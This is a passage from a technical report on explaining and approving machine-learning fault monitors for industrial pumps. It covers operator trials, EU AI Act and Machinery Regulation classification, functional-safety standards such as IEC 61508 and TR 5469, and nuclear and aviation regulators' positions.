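In the 2025 experiment on explanation styles, which concerned business processes, participants answered before and after seeing an explanation. Comparing the two answers shows which decisions the explanation changed. A plant could run a session like this in addition to the main comparison, but should not run it instead, because giving a first answer may make operators think harder than they would during a shift.

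Managers should set the pass criteria before the trial begins, as they should when testing the model itself. An explanation fails if it leads operators to accept too many missed faults, even if their average performance improves.

### Rare and dangerous faults

The faults that matter most are the hardest to include in a test, because a plant may have only one recording of a dangerous fault, or none. Suppose 24 operators each face the same recorded fault once and all respond correctly. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent. To show that it is below 1 per cent, the plant would need about 300 correct responses in a row. It cannot get these by reusing the same operators, because they would recognise the fault after the first time.

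A simulator lets developers create faults that the plant has never recorded, vary them, and give operators wrong outputs without endangering anyone. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group worked with ordinary alarms and looked up procedures on screen. The other also had an AI panel that gave the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm and recommended a procedure.

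That comparison tests the whole panel. If the second group does better, the reason could be the earlier warning, the displayed cause or the recommended procedure. Testing the explanation alone would require giving both groups the same warning and procedure but showing the cause to only one.

Simulated faults are only as realistic as the physical model that generates them, and the model is hardest to check for faults that nobody has measured, such as the coolant leaks that Godbole and colleagues had to simulate. Operators in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so a trial may underestimate how often they would make errors on a quiet night shift, though it can still show that one display misleads them more often than another. The plant can improve the evidence over time by replaying the readings from each new real fault, with and without the explanation, to operators who were not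 on duty when it happened.

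## What European Union law requires

No European Union law requires an explanation for every alert from a fault monitor. A plant or supplier has to work out first whether the monitor is a safety component, then which law covers it, and finally what that law requires someone to explain, and to whom.

The main law is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its strictest duties concern high-risk AI systems, and a fault monitor can become high-risk by two routes:

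- **The product route (Article 6(1)).** The monitor is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, or is itself a regulated product. The product must also need a third-party assessment before sale.
- **The infrastructure route (Article 6(2) and point 2 of Annex III).** The monitor is a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

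Under the Act, the company that develops or markets an AI system is its provider, and the plant that uses it is the deployer. A factory that builds a monitor for its own use is both. A fixed limit chosen by an engineer, such as the hypothetical pump's 9.0 mm/s trip limit, is not an AI system, so the Act does not apply to it.

### Is the monitor a safety component?

A component qualifies if it performs a safety function, or if its failure would endanger the health and safety of people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, tightened the first test in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property.

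The provider decides an AI system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), evidence of this purpose includes the instructions, the technical documentation and the sales material. If a provider advertises a maintenance tool in a brochure as a way to prevent dangerous breakdowns, the tool could therefore become a safety component without any change to the software.

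The second test applies regardless of the system's intended purpose. The Commission gives the example of an AI system designed to save energy by making a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Failures include missed detections, false alarms, gradual drift and late outputs, and the danger must be more than theoretical. This test matters most for monitors that people rely on.

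The 2026 amendment also excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Predictive maintenance is not on this list. The exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules just by calling its monitor an efficiency tool.

Whether a model is a safety component is less clear when a missed fault would damage only the machine. The definition covers danger to property as well as to people, so read literally it would include almost every maintenance model. The Commission's draft excludes purely financial loss but counts damage to property as harm, and a ruined bearing is arguably both financial loss and property damage.

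### Maintenance models in the draft guidelines

The Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation in May 2026. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, but anyone applying the guidelines should check for one. The draft predates the July amendment, so it contains the old definition of a safety component.

Its chapter on critical infrastructure lists six safety functions. Under paragraph 184(b), one of them is detecting the need for maintenance or inspections whose neglect "may directly lead to a risk" to the infrastructure and to physical harm. The European Commission gives the example of a system that detects worn parts, which is what many fault monitors do. Yet the same chapter excludes two predictive-maintenance systems:

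| Example in the draft | High-risk? | Main reason or purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in an electricity grid | Yes | It supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. |
| Warning a grid control centre of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage. |
| Predicting maintenance for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently of it. |
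| Predicting maintenance for roads | No | It is one precaution among several and not essential for safe operation. |
| Detecting heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | If it failed, people could be on a bridge when it collapsed. |
| Robots that patrol a heating plant | No | They can detect problems but not intervene. |

Paragraph 186 offers a way to reconcile the rule with the two exclusions. Under it, assessors should consider whether a redundant or backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. On this reading, a maintenance model is a safety component if nothing else would prevent the harm when the model misses a fault. This test roughly separates relied-on monitors from advisory ones.

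The gas-pipeline example fits this reading well, because the draft specifies that the other safety systems keep working. The two grid examples fit it less well, because both systems detect anomalies and inform people who then act. The control centre that receives an outage warning may switch loads, which is hard to distinguish from the load distribution in the high-risk example. The draft mentions other safety measures only for the excluded system, so these may be what separates the two, but it does not state that the high-risk system lacks them.

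Some of the other reasons conflict with the Commission's own rules:

- The outage example considers only false warnings. A missed outage could do more damage, and the Commission's chapter on products counts missed detections as failures.
- The patrol robots fall outside because they only detect problems, although paragraph 184 lists detection as a safety function.
- The draft excludes another system that finds anomalies in grid data, partly because a human operator checks them. Under paragraph 70, human involvement cannot by itself change a system's classification.
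- A traffic-flow optimiser is not high-risk, partly because traffic systems can function without it. The bridge monitor is high-risk although the draft describes it as "not needed for managing bridges and quays".

It is therefore safer for a supplier to list each fault the monitor should detect, and what would prevent harm if the monitor missed it, than just to copy the result of the most similar example. A relief valve on a gas pipeline protects against excess pressure, but not against corrosion that thins the pipe wall. It would not be a backup for a model that was the only check for corrosion between inspections years apart.

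Under paragraph 190 of the draft, the infrastructure route also requires the monitor's user to be an entity that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Two waterworks could therefore use identical monitors, but only the one identified as critical would have a high-risk system. That waterworks does not have to reveal its status to the supplier and can instead require compliance with the AI Act in its contract.

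The requirement of formal designation comes from the Commission's interpretation, which a court could reject as too narrow. The AI Act borrows the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers assets necessary for an essential service. Until this is settled, a utility that provides an essential service without being designated takes a risk if it ignores the rules.

The route also leaves out much of heavy industry, because factories, refineries and chemical plants are not on the list, however dangerous they are. The draft excludes oil pipelines, hydrogen, and safety components used in nuclear energy production, although the electrical parts of a nuclear plant could be included. AI in these places can still be high-risk under the product route.

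The AI Act lets a provider exempt some systems on the infrastructure route, for example those that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A monitor that is a safety component is unlikely to qualify. Under the draft, an AI system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres does not qualify, because it helps prevent damage and injury.

### Which law applies, and from when

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the 2026 amendment postponed them. It also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. Section A products have to meet the Act's requirements directly, while Section B products mostly follow their own sector's law. The result for fault monitors is:

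| The monitor is a safety component of | Main source of requirements | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Designated critical infrastructure | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Pressure equipment, a lift or another Section A product | AI Act, together with the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with AI requirements to be added by 2 August 2028 |

For high-risk AI in Section B products, the only parts of the AI Act that apply in full are the classification rule in Article 6(1), an article on real-world testing, and the final provisions. The articles on information for users, human oversight and the right to explanation do not apply. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, moving machinery to Section B removes it from the Act's technical obligations. Rail systems have been in Section B from the start.

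A summary that lists machinery among the products that must meet the AI Act's requirements from August 2028 is therefore out of date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, correctly gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but a machine builder who planned only for 2028 would miss the Machinery Regulation's start in January 2027.

Under the amendment, the new machinery requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* gives that date as the Commission's deadline for publishing them, so manufacturers will need to be ready sooner than this summary suggests.

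Many existing monitors will not have to meet the AI Act's requirements for years. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining the system counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a city's waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

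### What Articles 13 and 14 require

Article 13 concerns what the provider tells the plant. In the European Commission's online text of *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with clear instructions, which have to include:

- the system's intended purpose
- its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce it
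- known circumstances of use that could create risks to health and safety
- where applicable, its technical ability to provide information that helps to explain its output
- where applicable, information that helps the plant to interpret the output
- the arrangements for human oversight, and any technical aids to interpretation
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

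Most of this describes the system as a whole. The article does not require SHAP, a counterfactual or any other method, and it sets no minimum fidelity for explanations. The words "where applicable" make it doubtful that a provider must build in an explanation of each alert if the plant can interpret the output without one. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide to the article, links explainability techniques to several of these points. These techniques are one way to comply, but accurate text about what the model can and cannot detect may be more useful.

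For a monitor on a drinking-water pump, part of the instructions could read:

> This monitor detects worn bearings and misaligned shafts. In tests on pumps it had not been trained on, it missed 8 of 100 worn bearings. It does not detect leaks and has not been tested below 1,500 revolutions a minute. A fault score of 0.70 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of a fault.

An engineer could use these limits to plan inspections even when there are no alerts. The Salem autoencoder that missed every diffuser fault would need a similar warning, because the article covers performance limitations.

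Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

1. understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
2. stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, known as automation bias
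3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The third ability is the closest the article comes to requiring an explanation. The other four need different support, such as a second instrument that an operator can check before disregarding an alert.

The fourth and fifth abilities do not help when a fault monitor misses a fault, so if staff rely on the monitor, its overseers also need inspections or tests. Switching off the monitor does not make the pump safe, because a safe state would also require going back to fixed limits and more frequent inspections. If the model trips the pump, a general right to override it could defeat the protection. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow the provider to let staff stop the pump at any time but not cancel a trip.

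*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* describes automation bias in the Act as overtrust in AI outputs. The Act's article on human oversight refers to relying on the output, which is behaviour rather than attitude, so a plant would test for it by counting how often operators accept the monitor's errors, not by asking how much they trust it. The article does not require such a test, only that overseers can stay aware of the tendency, and a warning in a training course might satisfy that.

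### The right to explanation

Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The person must also consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

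Article 86 of the AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, and it expressly excludes "systems listed under point 2", which covers critical infrastructure. Being classed as high-risk as part of a product does not by itself put a monitor in Annex III. Article 86 therefore gives neither an operator nor a neighbour of the plant a right to an explanation of a fault alert, and a paper that cites it as a general right to explanation is mistaken about fault monitoring.

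The exception is easy to miss because the summary above the European Commission's online text of *Article 86* describes a right concerning high-risk systems listed in Annex III without mentioning that one of the annex's eight areas is excluded. The page warns that its summaries are not legally binding.

The right could still arise in a plant that used AI to judge its staff, because Annex III also covers employment, including some systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If a company sold a monitor that also rated technicians by how quickly they responded to alerts, and a manager used the rating to dismiss a technician, the technician could ask for an explanation. The explanation would have to cover the dismissal and the rating's role in it, but not why a vibration reading was high.

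Article 86 is also outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, so on its face it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then, it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right.

### AI in machinery

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers assemblies with a drive system and at least one moving part, which includes most pumps. It also covers safety components sold separately, which can be software.

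Its definition of a safety component is narrower than the AI Act's. The component must have a safety function, its failure must endanger people, not just property, and its maker must sell it separately. The machine must also be able to work without it or with an ordinary component in its place. A monitor could therefore be a safety component under one law but not the other, and only the AI Act's definition counts for classification under that Act.

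The strictest assessment procedures, which require assessment by an independent body before sale, apply to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. They also apply to machinery with such systems built in, but only for those systems.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term most naturally means a model that continues to learn in service, which would exclude one whose weights the developers fixed before delivery. A broader reading would include any learned model, because its behaviour came from data. A manufacturer with a fixed model should record which reading it used and ask the assessment body before relying on the narrower one. Even a fixed model could fall into another listed category, "logic units to ensure safety functions", which has its own assessment procedures.

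Two provisions come close to requiring explanations. Under the first, one of the regulation's ergonomic principles, manufacturers must, where relevant, adapt self-evolving machinery that works with varying levels of autonomy so that it communicates its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". "Operators" covers people who install, maintain and repair the machine, including maintenance engineers. A model that trips a pump could meet the principle with a message such as "Stopping: vibration has passed 9.0 mm/s". The provision adds little for a monitor that only raises alerts, because such a monitor has no planned actions to communicate.

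Under the second provision, it must be possible for the same kind of machinery to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, and the data must be kept for one year. A separate rule requires a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Both records serve only to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machinery complies with the regulation.

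This is of limited use to an accident investigator. If a trip failed to respond to early signs of wear 18 months before an accident, the decision data could be gone even though the software log still existed. Neither provision gives the plant or a private investigator access to these records. The plant should secure access in its contract with the supplier and keep its own copy of the readings, scores and displays for longer than a year.

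The Machinery Regulation also requires the control system to prevent any change to its settings or rules that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. For example, a tripping monitor could not learn from months of gradual wear that 9.5 mm/s was normal and raise its own limit.

The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to add rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Article 86 is not among the articles they must reflect. Until the new rules apply, machine builders have only the provisions above, although they can prepare by following Articles 13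 and 14 now. Technical standards will provide much of the missing detail.

### Two versions of the pump

In the first version of the invented pump, the learned model only advises staff, and a separate hard-wired trip stops the pump at 9.0 mm/s. In the second, the learned model itself trips the pump, and nothing else protects it. In both versions, a seized bearing could break the casing and injure someone nearby.

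The supplier describes the advisory model as a tool for planning repairs, so the model has no intended safety function. If it misses a worn bearing, the trip should stop the pump before anyone is hurt. The model is therefore probably not a safety component, provided that engineers have confirmed that every fault that could break the casing raises the vibration early enough for the trip to work. If a fault could break the casing without much vibration, the trip might not stop the pump in time, and the model could then count as a safety component.

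The learned trip is clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injury and its failure would endanger people. The law that applies to each version also depends on where the pump is:

| | Pump in a factory | Drinking-water pump in a designated waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| **Advisory model, separate trip** | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| **Learned trip, no other protection** | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements by 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation on the same dates, and probably Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act from 2 December 2027 |

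The bottom right cell is uncertain because the learned trip could be high-risk by both routes. The amended AI Act specifies which assessment procedure to follow when a system falls under both Annex III and a Section A law, but it has no matching rule for Section B, which now covers machinery. A cautious waterworks would ask its supplier to meet both sets of requirements. Nobody has a right to an explanation under Article 86 in any of the four cases.

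Article 4 of the AI Act covers ordinary AI systems too, so it applies to the advisory model. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with a system, taking account of what those staff know and how the plant uses the system. Since the 2026 amendment, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A sensible way to comply would be to teach operators what a score of 0.70 means and which faults the model misses.

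The waterworks could also change the advisory model's legal position without changing the software. If it removed the hard-wired trip and relied on operators to stop the pump when the model raised an alert, a missed fault could injure someone, so the model would probably become a safety component. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then provide technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. The waterworks should check for such a clause before it buys the monitor.

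## What functional-safety and AI standards say

Standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory, but assessors usually judge safety functions against them. IEC 61508, the basic standard for electrical and electronic safety functions, requires developers to show that a safety function will work when needed, which is harder when the function is a learned model. It does not require anyone to explain the model's output.

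### How engineers show that a trip will work

Under IEC 61508, engineers first identify what could injure someone and how often. They then reduce the risk through, in order of preference, safer design, protective devices, and information for users. A trip is a protective device. An explanation on an operator's screen is information for users, so it cannot make up for an inadequate trip.

Suppose that without a trip, the hypothetical pump's casing would break dangerously once in 10 years, and the plant can tolerate this once in 2,000 years. The trip may then fail on at most one in 200 demands. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this target falls in SIL 2. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year, the levels are:

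| Level | Average probability of failing on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Some failures are random, such as a worn-out relay. If hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate λ and technicians test the trip at intervals of T, a failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. The probability that the trip fails on demand is therefore roughly

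$$\text{PFD}\approx\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With 0.008 such failures a year and a yearly test, this gives 0.004, or one in 250, which meets the target.

Other failures are systematic, meaning that a design mistake causes them whenever the same conditions recur. Component failure rates do not cover these failures, so engineers control them by writing down each requirement, tracing it forward to the design and the tests, and tracing each test back to a requirement. For the hard-wired trip, an assessor can follow "stop the pump when vibration passes 9.0 mm/s" from the hazard to the setting, the wiring and the test result.

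### Where a learned model does not fit

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which also defines the usage levels from A1 to D, describes several points at which this method fails. A learned model has no written specification of its behaviour, because the training data take its place. An assessor therefore cannot trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement. Safety measures also interfere with each other. If developers add recordings of leaks so that the model stops missing them, its response to worn bearings may change too.

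IEC 61508 can be applied to much of the software around an AI model. ISO/IEC reviewed each of the standard's software techniques and judged most of them usable for at least part of an AI system. Coding standards, for example, apply to the libraries that run a model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody knew of adequate methods for Class III when the report appeared. ISO/IEC expect most deep-learning models to fall into Classes II and III. The class does not matter at usage level D, where the model cannot affect a safety function. At every other level, the scheme assumes the model stops learning before it enters service.

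In theory, ISO/IEC would let people treat a model as Class I if they could fully understand its behaviour. But ISO/IEC calls this the harder of two routes and considers it impractical to demand sufficient explanations from every Class II system. A partial explanation does not justify a claim of safety, because processing in an unexplained part of a neural network can invalidate that claim.

Developers can also extract what a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software. If attributions showed that the pump model relied on the 108 Hz peak of an outer-ring defect, an engineer could write a rule with a limit for that peak, and an assessor could trace the rule to a requirement. The rule may perform worse than the model, however. In the Siemens bearing study, the readable rule raised far more false alarms than the network.

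The easier route is to judge a model by how developers built and tested it. ISO/IEC suggest four checks on the data:

- Every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis has matching data.
- The test data cover the reasonable variations of each scenario.
- There are enough test data, and they are diverse enough.
- The model's results stay stable when the inputs vary in expected ways.

This restores some of the lost traceability, because an assessor can follow each hazard to a set of recordings instead of a line of code.

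### What the standards say about explanations

TR 5469 defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. It advises evaluators to ask whether the intended recipient can understand the information, whether the information is correct, complete and reproducible, and whether it gives the confidence required, but the report sets no pass marks for these criteria.

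Its successor, the TS 22440 series, should be more useful to assessors. BSI, the British standards body, says existing functional-safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that Part 1 will contain requirements for use together with those standards. Part 3 will contain examples, and the comment period on ISO/IEC's committee draft of that part closed on 11 April 2026.

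The most detailed document on explanations is ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025). The final draft from March 2025 has a separate heading for each audience, including users, developers, system integrators, evaluators, auditors and regulators. An annex covers risks such as confirmation bias, excessive persuasion and information overload.

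ISO/IEC's definition of an explanation in that draft covers both a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, and a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not the system used them. If the pump model raised an alert because of motor current, "Vibration is 5.0 mm/s, normally 2.0" could still justify the alert, although it misreports why the model raised it. A specification that cites TS 6254 should therefore require a rationale, because a justification alone could meet a requirement for an explanation.

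The draft also separates two meanings of "black box". A closed box is a model from which outsiders can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is a model that people cannot understand from its structure or content. A small decision tree that its supplier keeps secret is closed but not opaque, and a contract giving the assessor access would solve the problem. A large neural network would remain opaque even if the assessor had access to its weights.

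DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published as DIN SPEC 92001-3, is a general guide to explainability at every stage of a model's life. According to its scope statement, it provides a basis for writing specific requirements but is not itself a requirements specification. DIN still lists it as current.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. The most relevant here is a draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. These standards will also be voluntary, but they will carry more legal weight. Once the European Commission cites one of them in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

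| Document | Latest known status | Binding? | Audiences for explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | No, informative report | Developers, first responders and bystanders, as examples |
| TS 22440 series | Part 3 in draft in April 2026, Part 1 still listed as a project | No, but will contain requirements | None named in the scope of Part 1 |
| TS 6254 | Published in September 2025 | No, guidance | Many, each under its own heading in the final draft |
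| DIN SPEC 92001-3 | Published in August 2023 and current | No, guidance | Organisations in general |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft | No, but conformity will have legal effect | Deployers and the people who oversee the system, under the articles it supports |

### NIST's four principles applied to the pump

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a shorter, also non-binding framework, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) accept that some AI systems need no explanations. For those that do, they propose four principles and name developers, regulators and end users among the audiences.

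| Principle | Meaning | Evidence for the pump's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. | The display gives the operator three sentences about each alert. |
| Meaningful | The intended recipients understand the explanation. | Operators choose the right action in a trial. |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output. | The score falls when testers remove the reading that the display names. |
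| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough. | The display warns of a failed sensor or unfamiliar readings. |

The third principle corresponds to fidelity, which Phillips and colleagues distinguish from the accuracy of the system's decisions. They also accept that a short explanation leaves things out. "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" omits the forecasters' reasons but helps people act quickly. The pump's three sentences involve a similar compromise.

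Knowledge limits matter most for a monitor that people rely on. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird-identification program, which can reach its limits when someone shows it an apple or when a picture of a bird is too blurred. For the pump, the equivalents would be a shaft speed absent from the training data and readings that fit a healthy bearing and a worn one equally well.

The bird program can decline to answer, but if a monitor that staff rely on raised no alert because it was unsure, they would assume that the pump was healthy. The monitor should instead report that it cannot judge, and staff should go back to inspecting the pump until the monitor can.

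Such limits are hard to detect. ISO/IEC warn that checking each input against a simple range is unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. For example, the pump's training data might include vibration of 5.0 mm/s and a current of 90 A, but never both at the same time. ISO/IEC also warn that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

### Testing or understanding as grounds for approval

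Suppose a supplier asks an assessor to approve a learned model as the pump's only trip, with a target of one failure in 200 demands. On one view, the assessor needs only evidence of how the model behaves under test, not of how it works internally. TR 5469 describes a method in which the assessor treats the AI system as an ordinary mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour and calculates a confidence limit for its error rate, without relying on anyone's interpretation of a heatmap.

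The difficulty is the number of faults required. Testers need about 600 independent fault records, with no misses, to show at the usual 95 per cent confidence level that the model misses fewer than one dangerous fault in 200. SIL 3 would take about 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the test data resemble the data in service. That assumption failed for the bearing network, which did little better than guessing on unfamiliar bearings.

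*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for AI components in road vehicles, one that engineers can verify. The monitor detects failures of the AI component and triggers a safe state, so the safety case holds even if the AI fails without warning.

This does not transfer easily to a learned trip, whose most dangerous failure is to miss a fault. Any check that could recognise a missed fault would itself be a fault detector, so the plant could use it as the trip. The hard-wired limit at 9.0 mm/s is such a check. If the plant keeps it, the learned model can be advisory and no longer has to meet the target.

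The opposing position is that a safety argument needs causes, which performance statistics cannot supply. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument for automated driving. It points out that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, describes a chain from a triggering condition through an AI error to dangerous behaviour. SHAP produces a ranked list of features, and even an accurate list does not show what causes what.

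They derived 19 criteria from four safety publications, covering seven stages of development and use, and scored six types of explanation method against them. A method scored 2 if its type of output could satisfy a criterion, 1 if it could do so partly and 0 if it could not. Hazard identification had four criteria, so the maximum was 8. A structural causal model, which represents causes and effects as a network of arrows, scored 8. The best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, scored 3. The gap was therefore

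$$\frac{8-3}{8}=62.5\%$$

Causal methods had a 50 per cent advantage in both data management and incident investigation, but none at the other four stages, which include verification and monitoring in service.

These results depend partly on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. They took "cause" to mean something that would have a predictable effect if deliberately changed, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. Their scores also don't measure whether an explanation is correct, so a causal model with all its arrows wrong would still score 8.

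One trial measured how far a planned driving path changed when 1,996 driving clips were disturbed in seven ways, for example with fog or darkness. Comparing the clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven disturbances, but a fitted causal model linked only three of them to the path.

The argument also confuses causes in the model with causes in the machine. Developers can alter the pump model's inputs, as in a removal test, to find out what changes its score. They cannot learn from this that lost lubrication damages a bearing, that the damage raises vibration, or that a seized bearing can break the casing. Engineers know this chain from the physics of bearings and from past failures, and they need it for the hazard analysis whether or not anyone can explain the model.

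Testing is therefore the better way to estimate how often a model fails in known conditions, while understanding the model helps an assessor judge whether the result will hold in other conditions. Neither is likely to be enough for the learned trip, because few plants have 600 recorded faults and current explanations cannot make up for the missing data. The assessor should reject the learned trip and keep the hard-wired one.

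### An assurance case for the pump

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. In TR 5469, it is one way to present the overall argument for accepting an AI system. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 construct such an argument first, before they collect data or build the model.

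Suppose the plant keeps the hard-wired trip but wants to inspect the pump's bearings monthly instead of weekly, because a learned monitor now watches them. Staff would rely on the monitor between inspections. The main claim is that the change does not significantly increase the risk of injury, and it rests on four others:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The trip stops the pump before a worn bearing can break the casing. | The trip fails on about one in 250 demands, and engineers have analysed how bearings fail. | A fault that breaks the casing without much vibration |
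| The monitor detects most worn bearings. | In tests on pumps absent from the training data, it missed 8 of 100. | Conditions in service that differ from the tests |
| It responds to signs of wear. | Removing the peak at the bearing's fault frequency brings the score below the alert level in 85 of the 92 detected cases. Removing other peaks of similar size does so in 3. | A score that depends mainly on motor current |
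| Staff find out when the monitor cannot judge. | Testers changed the shaft speed and disconnected sensors, and the warning appeared each time. | An unfamiliar condition that triggers no warning |

The explanation is evidence for the third claim only. It does not change the miss rate, which could be as high as about 14 per cent given 8 misses in 100 recordings, but it helps the assessor decide how far to trust that figure outside the test conditions. Suppose all 100 recordings came from pumps at normal load, and the plant also wants approval for the busy summer months, when loads are higher. The removal test gives some reason to expect the monitor to work then too, because a worn bearing produces impacts at its fault frequency at any load. A few recordings at high load should confirm this.

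In the other seven detected cases, the monitor relied on something else, perhaps a real symptom the engineers did not expect or perhaps a shortcut. Until the engineers know which, the assessor could count those cases as misses when judging how well the monitor will work at high load, which would raise the misses from 8 to 15 in 100.

Explanations can weaken an assurance case more than they can strengthen it. If removing motor current had cleared most of the alerts, the assessor would have good reason to doubt that even a good test result applied in summer. The approval could then cover only normal load, with weekly inspections whenever the pump ran harder. The developers would also have to repeat the tests behind the second and third claims each time they retrained the model.

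## What nuclear, aviation and plant-safety regulators say

Standards help an assessor judge a monitor, but in nuclear power and aviation a regulator also has a say in whether anyone may use it. The authorities that have written about AI in nuclear plants, aircraft, refineries and control systems all want people to understand what a learned model is doing. So far they have mostly published advice and proposals, none of which requires anyone to explain each fault alert.

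### Advice, proposals and an indirect duty

The main text for nuclear power is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (September 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and US regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). They wrote it for developers, end users, licence applicants and holders, and other regulators. According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. Each regulator still makes its own assessment, so Britain may refuse a monitor that Canada accepts. The NRC also held a workshop that month on how its existing rules apply to AI. One purpose was to prepare for safety reviews of future AI applications, according to NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*.

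The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with concept papers. It described the first, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, as an early view of what it might expect from companies. A second issue followed in March 2024, according to the trade publication AIN (2024). In November 2025 EASA moved on to rulemaking with NPA 2025-07, which proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviation, like machinery, follows its own sector's law instead of the AI Act's articles, and the proposal is meant to bring the Act's high-risk requirements into aviation rules.

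Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and a further proposal, planned for 2026, that would connect the general specifications to existing aviation rules. EASA lists all related certification specifications among the texts it plans to amend, so the work could eventually affect how a manufacturer gets an engine monitor approved.

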